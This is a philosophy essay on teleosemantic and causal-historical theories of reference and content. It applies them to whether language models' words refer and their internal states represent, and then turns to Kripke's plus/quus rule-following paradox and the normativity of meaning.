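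A sentence gets its truth condition in much the same way as a bee's dance does. The truth condition is whatever must hold for the hearer's usual response to fulfil the sentence's function. This does not require speakers to think about other people's minds. A toddler who says "More juice!" may get some because her father comes to believe that she wants it, even if she has no concept of belief.

### One name, two histories

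In the causal-historical account, a chain of borrowing links Joan's use of "Feynman" to the physicist. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, points out that each remark about Feynman can both inform the hearer about him and serve as an example of how to use his name. Joan can therefore pick up the name from a remark meant only to teach her about physics.

We can describe the same events using Millikan's theory. Each use of "Feynman" copies earlier ones, and people have kept copying the name because it has often helped them exchange information about one man. The name's function in a sentence is therefore to stand for him. Both accounts imply that Joan refers to Feynman when she uses the name, even if she knows only that he was a physicist.

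The two theories differ over names that come to refer to something new. Travellers and merchants have long used "Madagascar" successfully because it matched the island, and that success helps explain why people use the name today. If recent selection determines functions, as some philosophers say about emus' wings, the name now refers to the island. Kripke had to appeal to a second intention to explain this change.

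The functional account does less well with a version of the Gödel story. Suppose everyone who knew Gödel has died and people now use his name only to discuss how the theorem's discoverer worked. What they say is mostly true of Schmidt, and suppose people keep using the name because what they say is useful. The functional account then seems to imply that "Gödel" now refers to Schmidt, even though the chain of borrowing leads back to Gödel. Philosophers who accept Kripke's judgement about the original story will probably find this implausible.

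The functional account's main advantage is that it explains borrowing without Kripke's requirement that the borrower intend to keep the same reference. On Millikan's account, Joan only has to copy the word as part of a practice that has served both speakers and hearers. Someone who calls his aardvark "Napoleon" copies the sound, but the new use persists because it helps people talk about the aardvark, so it has a different function.

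This also helps to explain what it is for a convention to pair a word with a man, which Joseph Almog's argument left open. Millikan can say that the pairing consists in people continuing to use the word partly because it has matched him.

But the functional account needs the chain too. Thousands of men are called John Smith, and a use of the name refers to one of them because it descends from earlier uses for him. The first use of a name has no earlier uses to copy, so it can get a function only from the purpose of the person who introduces it, who must already be able to think about the thing being named. Millikan's theory therefore explains the cooperative link that Kripke did not, but only if her account of concepts also succeeds.

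Kawczyński divides the explanation differently. He thinks Kripke's dubbings and chains can explain what a name's reference depends on, while biosemantics supplies the facts that make one such explanation correct. He adds that biosemantics can do this without identifying the function responsible for a meaning. That may show that an answer exists, but to settle a disputed case such as "Gödel" we need to know which function the name has.

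### Facts that cannot affect the thinker

Peacocke also asked why a belief should have its full content and not a reduced one. Suppose Joan believes that all stars are hot. Only some stars can affect her, so a teleosemanticist might have to say that her belief is true as long as those stars are hot.

Millikan replies that everyday beliefs with "all" in them usually concern small groups, such as the cookies someone baked or the students taking an exam. Every member can matter. If one cookie is left, it is a mistake to act as if they have all been eaten. Past uses of this kind establish a rule for beliefs about all members of a group, and the same rule then applies to beliefs about all stars.

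She illustrates the point with an imaginary bet. Peacocke believes that all Londoners are under seven feet tall, and she bets him a million pounds that a newspaper advertisement will find one who is taller. He might win because every Londoner over seven feet is in jail or never hears about the advertisement. But that would be luck, whereas the Normal way for his belief to help him is by being true.

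One could object that the past cases support two rules, since "every cookie" and "every cookie that can affect me" cover the same cookies in the cookie example. Millikan says a brain has no systematic way of producing beliefs that match only the facts that will later affect the believer. That is true, but the brain also has no way of checking distant stars. A better reason to prefer the simpler rule is that we can explain why such beliefs were useful without mentioning which cookies could affect anyone. This seems a fair answer to Peacocke, provided the least detailed explanation of past success determines content.

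Beliefs about tomorrow are easier for a theory based on use to explain, though they are a problem for anyone who explains all content by causes, because no future event can cause a present thought. People who believed that it would rain the next day, and so brought in their firewood, benefited when it did rain. A theory based on use can include *the day after this belief* in the rule, much as a bee's dance represents places by their relation to the sun, so the event that makes today's belief true does not need to have influenced past selection.

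### Quarks and unicorns

Quarks are everywhere, but physicists learn about them only from particular experiments, and other people learn about them from physicists. A concept could therefore have the function of collecting this information. But the people who introduced the concept could not borrow it from anyone or point to a sample. A description must have done much to fix what the concept referred to, as it did for eka-aluminium, and a teleosemanticist then has to explain how the concepts in the description get their content. Some of these, such as *particle*, may be nearly as hard to explain as *quark*. The concept *democracy* raises a similar problem, because people who introduce or revise it disagree about what counts as an example.

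Unicorns are even harder for Millikan's account, since there are none to recognise again. It may help to treat the unicorn concept as composed of simpler concepts, but Vulcan is harder to explain, as it is for causal theories. Le Verrier's concept-forming mechanism was like the mechanism that changes an octopus's skin when there is nothing for the skin to match, so it is unclear what function his concept could have derived from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories generally aim to explain what thoughts refer to, not how people conceive of those things. Thoughts about Vulcan and Santa Claus both refer to nothing, so the theory needs something more to explain why they are different thoughts.

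## Whether language models' words and internal states have content

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Engineers train it on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. A model trained only on text has never seen a cat or met a mathematician, which is a reason to doubt that anything in it could be about either. However, causal-historical theorists think Joan can refer to Feynman without having met him, so the model's lack of direct contact may not rule out reference.

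Whether the words in a model's output refer to anything is a different question from whether its internal states represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. She has beliefs and desires, but we can still ask whether the French words mean anything when she says them. Conversely, a model's words might refer to things even if its internal states represent nothing.

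### Does a model's "Peano" refer to Peano?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use two cases to show what reference requires. In the first, some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Everything Luke has heard about Peano comes from a one-sentence article containing the same mistake, but his word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

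Suppose a model trained on that article outputs the sentence. Sceptics say that the model receives only the shapes of words, and that shapes do not determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people produced these shapes while using "Peano" to refer to Peano, and that this history can fix the reference even if the model has no access to it. They conclude that the model's word refers to Peano if the model is part of the community. They think its ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of this, but they don't claim the argument is decisive.

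They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If he learned to send sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that reference does not require seeing or touching things. But Izzy is a human who wants to communicate, so his case does not show that a system without intentions could refer.

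According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 that proper names and some other terms in a model's output can meet Kripke's conditions for successful reference. On Koch's account, these terms inherit their reference from the training data, which connects them to earlier human uses.

### The disputed intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this conclusion. They appeal to Kripke's condition on reference borrowing. Applied to names, their argument is:

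1. A name borrows its reference only if its user intends, at least implicitly, to use it as others do.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So the names in their outputs do not borrow a reference.

Both sides agree that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, reject the first premise because they think existing theories of reference include requirements that suit only humans. Mandelkern and Linzen find a weak version of the first premise plausible and leave the second open. They warn against demanding more of models than of children, who use names successfully without any clear idea of a speech community.

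Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes that's what she means, but what she said still seems false. Her intention appears to determine what "bat" means here. If a model with no intentions produced the same sentence, they argue, nothing would determine whether it was about an animal or a baseball bat.

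The example shows that Sita's intentions determine what she means by "bat", but something else might determine what the word refers to in a model's output. A causal-historical theorist could say that it refers to the animal when the output descends from earlier uses of the word for the animal, just as a use of "John Smith" refers to a particular man when it descends from earlier uses of the name for him. But it is hard to say which of the millions of sentences in the training data a particular output descends from.

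Cappelen and Dever avoid this difficulty by adapting Evans's theory. They propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what the model has stored under that name, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. This is a serious problem for any theory that assigns each name a single source.

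Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing, because copying preserves what Carson meant. This seems to weaken their first premise, since it implies that a word can refer without an intention in whatever produced that copy of it, as long as the process preserves the reference. They reply that a model, unlike a photocopier, does not preserve the meanings of its inputs. A model does not preserve whole texts, but it might still preserve the reference of a name when it uses the name in a new sentence.

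In support of the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) and gives "bat" the same vector whichever meaning it has. This is true at the first step, but Goldstein and Levinstein explain that later steps change the vector according to the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also note that the same kind of program can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for language. But one could say something similar about nerve impulses, which carry information about both sounds and smells.

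Their better argument is about what explains a speaker's words. When someone asks Sita the way to New York University, she answers partly because of her beliefs about the place and her desire to help. A model instead calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. But this calculation might involve states that represent places, so whether the second premise is true depends partly on whether a model's internal states have content.

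Supporters of causal-historical theories already disagreed about how much intention a speaker needs to borrow a word's reference, so the dispute does not refute those theories. Kripke's version makes it hard for a model's words to refer, but it may be much easier if Millikan is right that a speaker only has to copy a word within a practice that serves speakers and hearers.

Rhee accepts that reference can pass through training data but complains that this makes reference look "too thin". A historical link from an output to a person does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas or uses what it has stored about each. Rhee proposes that reference depends on a whole pattern of descriptions, distinctions and corrections. Kripke's followers can reply that reference has to be thin, since Luke can refer to Peano with almost no such pattern. But Rhee is right that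 a chain of use does not explain what happens inside the model.

### Training as a form of selection

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Before training, they do nothing useful. During training, a program measures how far each prediction is from the correct one and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many changes, the network has its weights because they reduced errors. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this resembles natural selection closely enough to give the weights functions.

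They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error. They think this difference does not matter, because either process can establish what counts as success. Their view is plausible if learning from feedback can create functions, as Shea and Dretske believe, though such learning would not satisfy Neander's narrower definition of function for physiology.

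Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, compare language models with Swampman. Neither evolved, but on Shea's theory both could acquire content by learning. Presumably a network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would at first represent nothing, even if it produced the same text.

Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. The program's training, rather than anything in its calculations, explains why this number is about credit. In training, it received millions of old case histories and adjusted its weights to bring its scores closer to those of human assessors. With other training data, the same network might have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever use a Kripke-style causal account to explain what "high risk" means in such a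 system, and a teleofunctional account to explain how the system applies it to someone like Lucie.

The example also shows how hard it can be to say what training selected for. Training rewarded SmartCredit for agreeing with the assessors, so its function might be to estimate how creditworthy Lucie is or to predict what an assessor would say about her. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from her neighbourhood, a low score might correctly predict their judgment but underestimate her creditworthiness.

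### Predicting text or getting the facts right

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's vectors could be about anything outside language. They distinguish this from other things researchers call "grounding", such as linking words to sensory images or to a database. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) thinks the problem remains unsolved but agrees that the connection with the world is the kind of grounding that matters.

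Their answer combines two conditions that teleosemanticists already use. A state must carry information about something, and selection must have favoured it because it carried that information. Text can supply the information indirectly, since people write about things they have dealt with. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

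The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training, the first stage of training, rewards a model only for predicting text, so it favours a false sentence if that is the most likely continuation. Many developers then fine-tune the model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further changes to the weights. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that this can give a model the task of producing true answers, because it selects against some answers for being false. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider fine-tuning their most straightforward case.

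However, people reward the answers they believe to be true. If people are wrong about 5 questions in 100, a model that matches their beliefs will earn more approval than one that matches the facts. The choice between beliefs and facts resembles the choice between dark specks and flies for the frog, but here the nearer candidate, people's beliefs, explains the reward better. The case for factual content is stronger when people check the answers before rating them, because the facts then help determine which answers they approve.

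### When is "Warsaw" a mistake?

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move outputs "Warsaw" when someone asks for Poland's capital. If its words refer in the ordinary way, its answer is false, however the developers trained it. But whether one of its internal states also misrepresents something depends on why training favoured that state.

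| Why training favoured the state | What the state represents | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| It matched the word that usually came next | "Warsaw" is the likely next word | Accurate |
| It matched the city that was the capital | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Misrepresentation |

In the second row, the model is like the honeybee whose dance directs others to a mown field.

Williams shows that a system may do one thing by means of another, so we can't simply assign the first row to models that have only had pre-training and the second to fine-tuned models. A model might predict text partly by keeping track of real capitals. Its state would then misrepresent Poland even though "Warsaw" was a successful prediction. Conversely, a fine-tuned model might still rely on states that only track which words go together. It would then fail at its task of giving a true answer, but those states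 would be accurate.

### What experiments could show

Researchers have found that the internal states of text-trained models often mirror the world. For example, words for similar colours tend to produce states that are close together. But this resemblance is not enough for representation, since the model may be using only patterns in how people write about colours, and those patterns also mirror the colours. Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to the claim that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality. They cite a 2026 study in which many of the reported similarities between models disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow.

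A better test is to change a model's internal states and see whether its output changes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could tell from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered those states, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the board to predict text. It is weaker evidence that language models represent the wider world, because a list of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, whereas no amount of text determines which city is Poland's capital.

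Williams proposes that researchers alter a model's states to match either countries' real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. The two differ for Australia, which people often mention together with Sydney although its capital is Canberra. For a model with only pre-training, researchers should measure how well it predicts text, and for a fine-tuned one, how often its answers are true. An existing experiment found that disturbing states linked to a city's latitude and longitude made two models worse at naming its country. But it tested only the match with real geography, and it measured true answers although neither model had been fine-tuned on human feedback.

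If these theories are right, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for content. In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that receives images might still represent only patterns of pixels. They are more interested in recent robots whose training rewards them for what their actions achieve. They also suggest that, because a model's training differs so much from human learning, its states might represent features of the world for which people have no concepts. If so, we can't assume that a state linked to the word "Warsaw" has the same content as a person's thought about Warsaw.

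Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a system can have states with content without being conscious, understanding language or having a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models represent things, but consider it an open question whether models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable dispositions to act. Teleosemanticists who attribute content to simple signals, such as a beaver's splash, already accept that content is not enough for consciousness, since nobody thinks the splash is conscious. Someone who agrees with Dretske that the character of an experience depends on what it represents may think content is relevant to whether a model is conscious, but must still explain which states with content are experiences.

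## Whether correctness needs an irreducible "ought"

People learn a word from a limited number of examples, yet applying it to a case nobody has met before can be correct or incorrect. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Kripke argued that it is surprisingly hard to say what settles such cases. He presented the argument as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*), not quite as Wittgenstein's or his own. If the argument works, neither causal histories nor functions can explain what anyone means.

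### Plus and quus

Suppose Joan has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5, because until now she has meant quus by it:

*x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.*

All of Joan's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic's suggestion that she meant quus is absurd, but Kripke asks which fact about Joan makes it false. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) explains that the sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, with perfect memory. If she still cannot find one that shows she meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there was no such fact. The same reasoning applies to what she means now.

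Joan might say she learned a rule for adding, to count out two collections and then count them together. But she has only ever counted small collections, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that gives 5 for large ones. If she explains "count" with another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that too. A mental picture of adding doesn't help, because it also fits more than one way of continuing to new cases.

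The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Suppose the word "grue" applies to green things until some future date and to blue things after it. Every green sample anyone has used to teach the word "green" was also grue, so the samples alone do not settle what "green" will apply to after that date.

### Why dispositions seem to fail

A natural reply is that Joan meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. She was disposed to answer 125 even before anyone asked.

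But people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Joan would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and Joan's dispositions then fit both. Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answers that we can imagine the same glass on another planet, but to add the largest numbers Joan might need a brain the size of the universe. What she would do with such a brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now, just as it doesn't show her chances of becoming world chess champion.

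People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions fix what he means, he means a strange function for which 28 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake. Jared Warren proposes counting only what people are stably disposed to answer when clear-headed and when nothing interferes with their thinking. But a clear-headed person who meant quus and answered 125 would be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that any description of normal conditions can exclude such a case without mentioning what the person means.

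Kripke thought these failures had a common source. Someone who meant nothing by the sign "\*" might still be disposed to give a definite answer to every question of the form "What is *m* \* *n*?", but none of the answers would be right or wrong. Liebesman points out in *The Normativity of Meaning* that a defender of the dispositional view can deny that a habit of blurting out numbers is a disposition to *use* a symbol. The defender must then say what using a symbol is without relying on the idea of meaning something by it.

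### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, agrees that dispositions are not enough. She thinks to mean plus is to have the purpose of adding. Some purposes are instructions that people give themselves, but an instruction needs a further purpose that determines how to follow it. To stop this regress, Millikan says, our most basic purposes must be ones that nothing in the mind expresses. She takes these to be biological.

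Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after anything that might be a female. He does not fly straight at her, but turns so as to meet her further along her path. Females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, so a simple rule gives the right turn:

*turn = a − v/10 ± 180°*

Here *a* is the angle of the female's image from the centre of the male's retina, and *v* is the image's speed in degrees per second. If *a* is 60 and *v* is 100, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees. The fly presumably has no inner statement of this rule. But following it has brought males to females, which helps explain why male hoverflies have the turning mechanism. Following the rule is therefore one of the fly's biological purposes, and the rule specifies how far to turn even if no fly has ever seen an image at exactly that angle and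 speed.

Millikan then raises a sceptical challenge. Suppose no successful male hoverfly ever saw an image moving in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Under the "quoverfly rule", a male makes the usual turn except at those speeds, when he does nothing. This rule fits every past success, but Millikan denies that hoverflies have the purpose of following it, because the exception did nothing to bring males and females together. Likewise, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Even if all hoverflies were blind to images at those speeds, and so disposed to follow the quoverfly rule, she would say their purpose was still to follow the original one.

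Unlike hoverflies, which inherit their rule, people have to learn to add. Millikan accounts for learned purposes with derived functions, like that of the octopus's green pattern. An innate mechanism makes rats avoid the taste of whatever they ate shortly before an illness, so a rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding things that taste like soap. In the same way, Joan's arithmetic lessons, together with innate mechanisms for forming concepts, could have given her the purpose of adding. The pupil who forgets to carry could have this purpose too, which would make 28 a mistake.

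Millikan leaves it to psychologists to identify these mechanisms. Her account shows how a person could have a purpose that goes beyond their past answers and dispositions, but not how lessons in small sums give them the purpose of adding.

### Does only addition explain the successes?

Joan's past successes fit quus as well as plus, so Millikan needs plus alone to explain them. She treats quus as addition with an exception that plays no part in the explanation. But the sceptic can instead describe plus as quus with an exception, using a third function, zus, which gives 5 when both numbers are less than 57 and otherwise gives their sum.

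| Numbers | Plus | Quus | Zus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |

Someone who started with quus and zus could define plus as quus for small numbers and zus for the rest. Plus would then look like the rule with an exception. So we cannot tell which rule is simpler just by seeing which definition has an extra clause.

Millikan admits that she assumes an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, and says that defending this assumption is a separate project. Lewis relied on the same difference when he said that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" than adding. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both mathematical functions and properties like green, which matter to scientific laws.

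A teleosemanticist can do better by asking why adding was useful. If Joan has 7 apples and buys 5 more, she will have 12, and knowing this helps her decide whether she has enough for a pie. Her answers were useful because combining two separate collections of any size gives a collection with as many members as their sum. The combined collection does not always have *x* quus *y* members, since 68 apples and 57 apples make 125. To explain Joan's successes with quus, we would have to add that quus agrees with the sum for small numbers, so the explanation would still rely on the sum. Similarly, at speeds no male hoverfly had met, the original rule would still lead a male to a female, and doing nothing would not.

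This argument is less helpful if quus differs from plus only for numbers larger than any collection that could exist. The teleosemanticist then has to assume that an exception that made no difference is not part of the explanation. This seems fair, since biologists need the same assumption. Without it, nobody could say that the function of hearts is to pump blood, rather than to pump blood until next Tuesday. If the sceptic rejects it, the sceptical argument threatens functions and scientific laws as much as meaning.

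The assumption excludes rules with idle exceptions, but it does not solve every problem of indeterminacy. *Food* and *something small, dark and moving* are both fairly natural descriptions of what a frog detects, and neither is the other with an exception added.

Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, objects more generally that nothing, considered in itself, can determine when a word applies correctly, because people can interpret anything in more than one way. The sceptic could accept everything Millikan says about Joan's history and still ask why it makes her mean plus and not quus. One answer is that Joan's history, like the causal relation between Tib and his name, does not have to be interpreted. Millikan proposes that meaning plus consists in having a certain history, as being water consists in being H2O. We should judge the proposal by what it explains, including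 why Joan's answers help her.

### From "correct" to "ought"

Kripke also made a different complaint about dispositions, which would apply to functions too. He said the relation between what someone means and what she goes on to do is "normative, not descriptive". If Joan means plus, it follows only that she *should* answer 125, not that she *will*.

Philosophers have tried to derive this "should" from meaning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their main attempt the simple argument and traces it to a 1989 paper by Boghossian:

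1. "Green" means green when Joan uses it.
2. So it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
3. So she ought to apply "green" only to green things.

Almost everyone accepts the step from 1 to 2, but the step from 2 to 3 is contested. Souza Filho (2025), in *Semantic naturalism and the normativity of meaning*, explains why it matters. Hume and G. E. Moore argued that no description of the natural world implies anything about what people ought to do. If they were right and meaning does imply something about what people ought to do, then meaning is not a natural fact. But if meaning implies only that some uses are correct and others are not, their arguments do not apply.

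The obligation is hard even to state. Joan cannot have a duty to apply "green" to everything green, because there are too many green things. If we say instead that she ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green, it strictly follows only that she has no duty to call a red tomato green, not that she has a duty to avoid calling it green. Daniel Whiting avoids both problems by replacing "ought" with "may", so that Joan may apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green.

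Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, reject the contested step however one states its conclusion. They say "correct" can just sort things into two groups. For example, it is correct to call a rod a metre long if and only if it is the same length as the standard metre bar, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to describe rods correctly. If there were a norm that people ought to kick tables, then a thing's being a table would imply that people ought to kick it, but the "ought" would come from the norm and not from the table. Anandi Hattiangadi similarly argues that even if Joan ought to carry an umbrella when it rains, a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why.

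Some normativists reply that correctness is more than truth. Playing the right notes makes a performance of the Moonlight Sonata correct, but its correctness is a further fact about it. Similarly, they say, being true makes a use of "green" correct, but its correctness is a further, normative fact. Glüer and Wikforss answer that this further status would divide uses of "green" exactly as truth does, so normativists still have to show that a theory of meaning needs it.

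Whiting argues that the obligation is real but that other considerations can override it, just as a threat to someone's life can override the duty to keep a promise. Verheggen finds no support for this. If she points at a green lawn and says "This grass is red" because she feels like it, she has said something false. But she has used "red" with its usual meaning, and it is hard to see why anyone should criticise her as a speaker of English. If she were lying, the objection would be moral. Verheggen seems right, and the simple argument fails without a further premise about what speakers owe each other.

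### Better arguments for an "ought"

Verheggen nevertheless thinks that meaning is normative in another way. Rain gives Joan a reason to stay in only if she cares about staying dry, and it would still be raining if she stopped caring. But whenever she wants to say something, she has to take account of what her words mean. If she wants to tell the truth, she should apply "rich" only to rich people, and if she wants to mislead someone, she may have to apply it to a poor person. Which of these instructions applies always depends on her aims, but Verheggen claims that having some such instructions is part of meaning something, so if none applied to Joan, she would no longer mean rich by "rich".

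This claim is more plausible than the simple argument's conclusion, though a speaker might only want to say something meaningful and not care whether it was true. It is also compatible with naturalism, as Verheggen says. If a natural fact could fix when "rich" applies correctly, that fact and Joan's aims would together yield the instructions. Verheggen's opposition to naturalism comes from her earlier claim that no natural fact could fix correct application.

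As Boghossian sets out, Allan Gibbard defends the stronger view that claims about meaning imply claims about what people ought to believe, and that some combination of normative and natural concepts can fully define meaning. Gibbard points out that nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. There could be practical reasons to believe both, for instance if a demon would otherwise destroy the world, but Gibbard means an ideal "ought" that ignores such reasons. He thinks the best explanation is that this "ought" is part of what "nothing" means.

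Boghossian replies that the "ought" comes from belief. A person with conclusive evidence that two claims cannot both be true ought not to believe both, whatever words she uses. Gibbard connects belief to language by treating belief as accepting sentences, but infants and animals have beliefs without sentences to accept. Even if Gibbard is right, his view does not rule out a teleosemantic theory. He says that only the *concept* of meaning is normative, and that the property it picks out is natural. The fact that Joan means plus could then consist in facts about her history, although anyone who says that she means plus would also be saying something about what she ought to accept.

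In 1989 Boghossian presented the normativity of meaning as the fact that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, but he also wrote as if this implied an "ought". He changed his position in *The Normativity of Content* (2003), where he denied that the meanings of words imply obligations, because a speaker can deliberately assert what is false. He argued that belief does involve an "ought", because nobody can fully understand what it is to believe that Mallory reached the summit of Everest without understanding that one ought to believe it only if it is true.

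It does not follow that the *content* of the belief is normative, because someone can hope that Mallory reached the summit, or merely consider the idea, without being under any such obligation. Boghossian suggested that content might still be normative if we can understand these other attitudes only by first understanding belief. To want something, for example, a person must believe that it is not already so, or at least be unsure. He left the question open because considering an idea might not depend on belief like this.

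He also thought that naturalists had special reason to accept this route from belief to content, because they explain what a thought represents in terms of when someone would believe it. Many causal theories do this, but Papineau's does not, because it explains the contents of desires first.

Boghossian now thinks the harder problem is justification. When Joan sees a leaf and says "That's green", her understanding of the word seems to give her a reason to use it. A disposition to say "green" would not give her one, and neither would a history of selection that she knows nothing about. Millikan aims to say what makes it true that Joan means plus, and does not try to find something in Joan's mind that justifies her answers. Boghossian admits that other theories do not solve the problem of justification either, and he offers only the hint that understanding a word might produce an intuition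 that it applies.

### Standards without obligations

If meaning implies no obligations, a teleosemanticist only has to explain correctness. Shea says correctness is "not genuinely normative, in the sense of prescribing what one ought to do", at least for animal signals and for brain states that people are not aware of. The theory has to explain why a bee's dance is incorrect when there is no nectar, but it does not have to show that the bee ought to have danced differently.

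Millikan does call truth normative, but by this she means that a sincere speaker has the purpose of saying what is true and can fail to achieve it. Her example of a rat shows that such a purpose need not involve an "ought". Suppose a rat eats corn and then happens to fall ill from an infection. It acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, and keeps that purpose even if corn is the only food around and it will starve. If it eats the corn, it fails to achieve that purpose, but nobody would say that it has done anything it ought not to do.

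A normativist may object that this changes the subject, because Kripke asked what Joan *should* answer, whereas the teleosemanticist describes what her mechanisms have the function of producing. The objection is fair if the simple argument is sound, since the meaning of "green" would then include an obligation that a purely descriptive standard leaves out. If the argument is unsound, the meaning includes no such obligation.

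The objection has more force against a theory of belief. If Boghossian is right that a person ought to believe only what is true, a full account of belief must explain this "ought". A teleosemanticist can say that beliefs have the function of being true, but Joan could accept this and still ask why she should care about the function. She might care because false beliefs tend to frustrate her plans, but then the obligation would depend on what she wants, and Boghossian denies that it does.

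Hattiangadi has argued that if meaning were normative in the prescriptive sense, an argument like Moore's would show that it could not be reduced to natural facts. Liebesman is unconvinced, because Moore's argument is disputed even in ethics and seems to show at most that normative and natural *concepts* are different. A fact can also imply an "ought" without being one, so natural facts about meaning might have normative consequences. Hume would reject this, but a philosopher who accepts it can be both a naturalist and a normativist about meaning.

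### What the rival accounts explain

Some philosophers conclude that facts about content are irreducible. Boghossian is inclined to believe this of thoughts, though not of words. Quus is a function that differs from plus only for enormous numbers. If Joan definitely means plus, but nothing in her behaviour or brain rules out her meaning quus, then some further fact must make it true that she means plus. Kripke called the appeal to such a fact desperate. He thought it left the state of meaning plus mysterious, and asked how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many sums. His critics answer that he simply assumes that every genuine fact about meaning must consist in facts of some other kind.

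This view gives "+" a definite meaning by saying that Joan's state has that content, but it doesn't explain how. It also doesn't explain why lessons with small numbers put her into that state or why brain damage could take her out of it, and it doesn't clearly explain how the state guides her. Boghossian argues that to apply a general rule to a particular sum, she must infer what the rule requires, and that inferring is itself a way of following a rule. Alexander Miller replies that someone trained in a practice can apply a rule without a further inference, but adds that we cannot explain this training without mentioning meaning.

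Verheggen also rejects reduction, but she goes further. She follows Davidson in arguing that a person can have thoughts or a language only if she has talked with someone else about things they both respond to, since only this could make her aware that she might be mistaken. The argument is informative about what meaning requires, but it implies that creatures without language have no thoughts, which is hard to accept of infants and apes.

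Other philosophers try to explain meaning in terms of consciousness. Joan can tell that she means plus without studying her past, which would make sense if meaning plus were a conscious state she could notice. But even if adding comes with a distinctive feeling, someone who meant quus might have the same feeling when she worked out small sums, and the feeling doesn't seem to determine how she should answer "68 + 57". Joan also doesn't need to have any particular experience to mean plus by "+".

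A defender could say that conscious thoughts, unlike feelings, have their content built in. Millikan concedes that the sceptic's argument works only if this is false. She thinks Wittgenstein gave good reasons to reject it by showing that we do not treat introspection as the final test of what people mean. If it is true, the account explains why Joan knows what she means, but it becomes another theory of irreducible content, and it too must explain how a conscious state can settle the answers to sums she has never considered.

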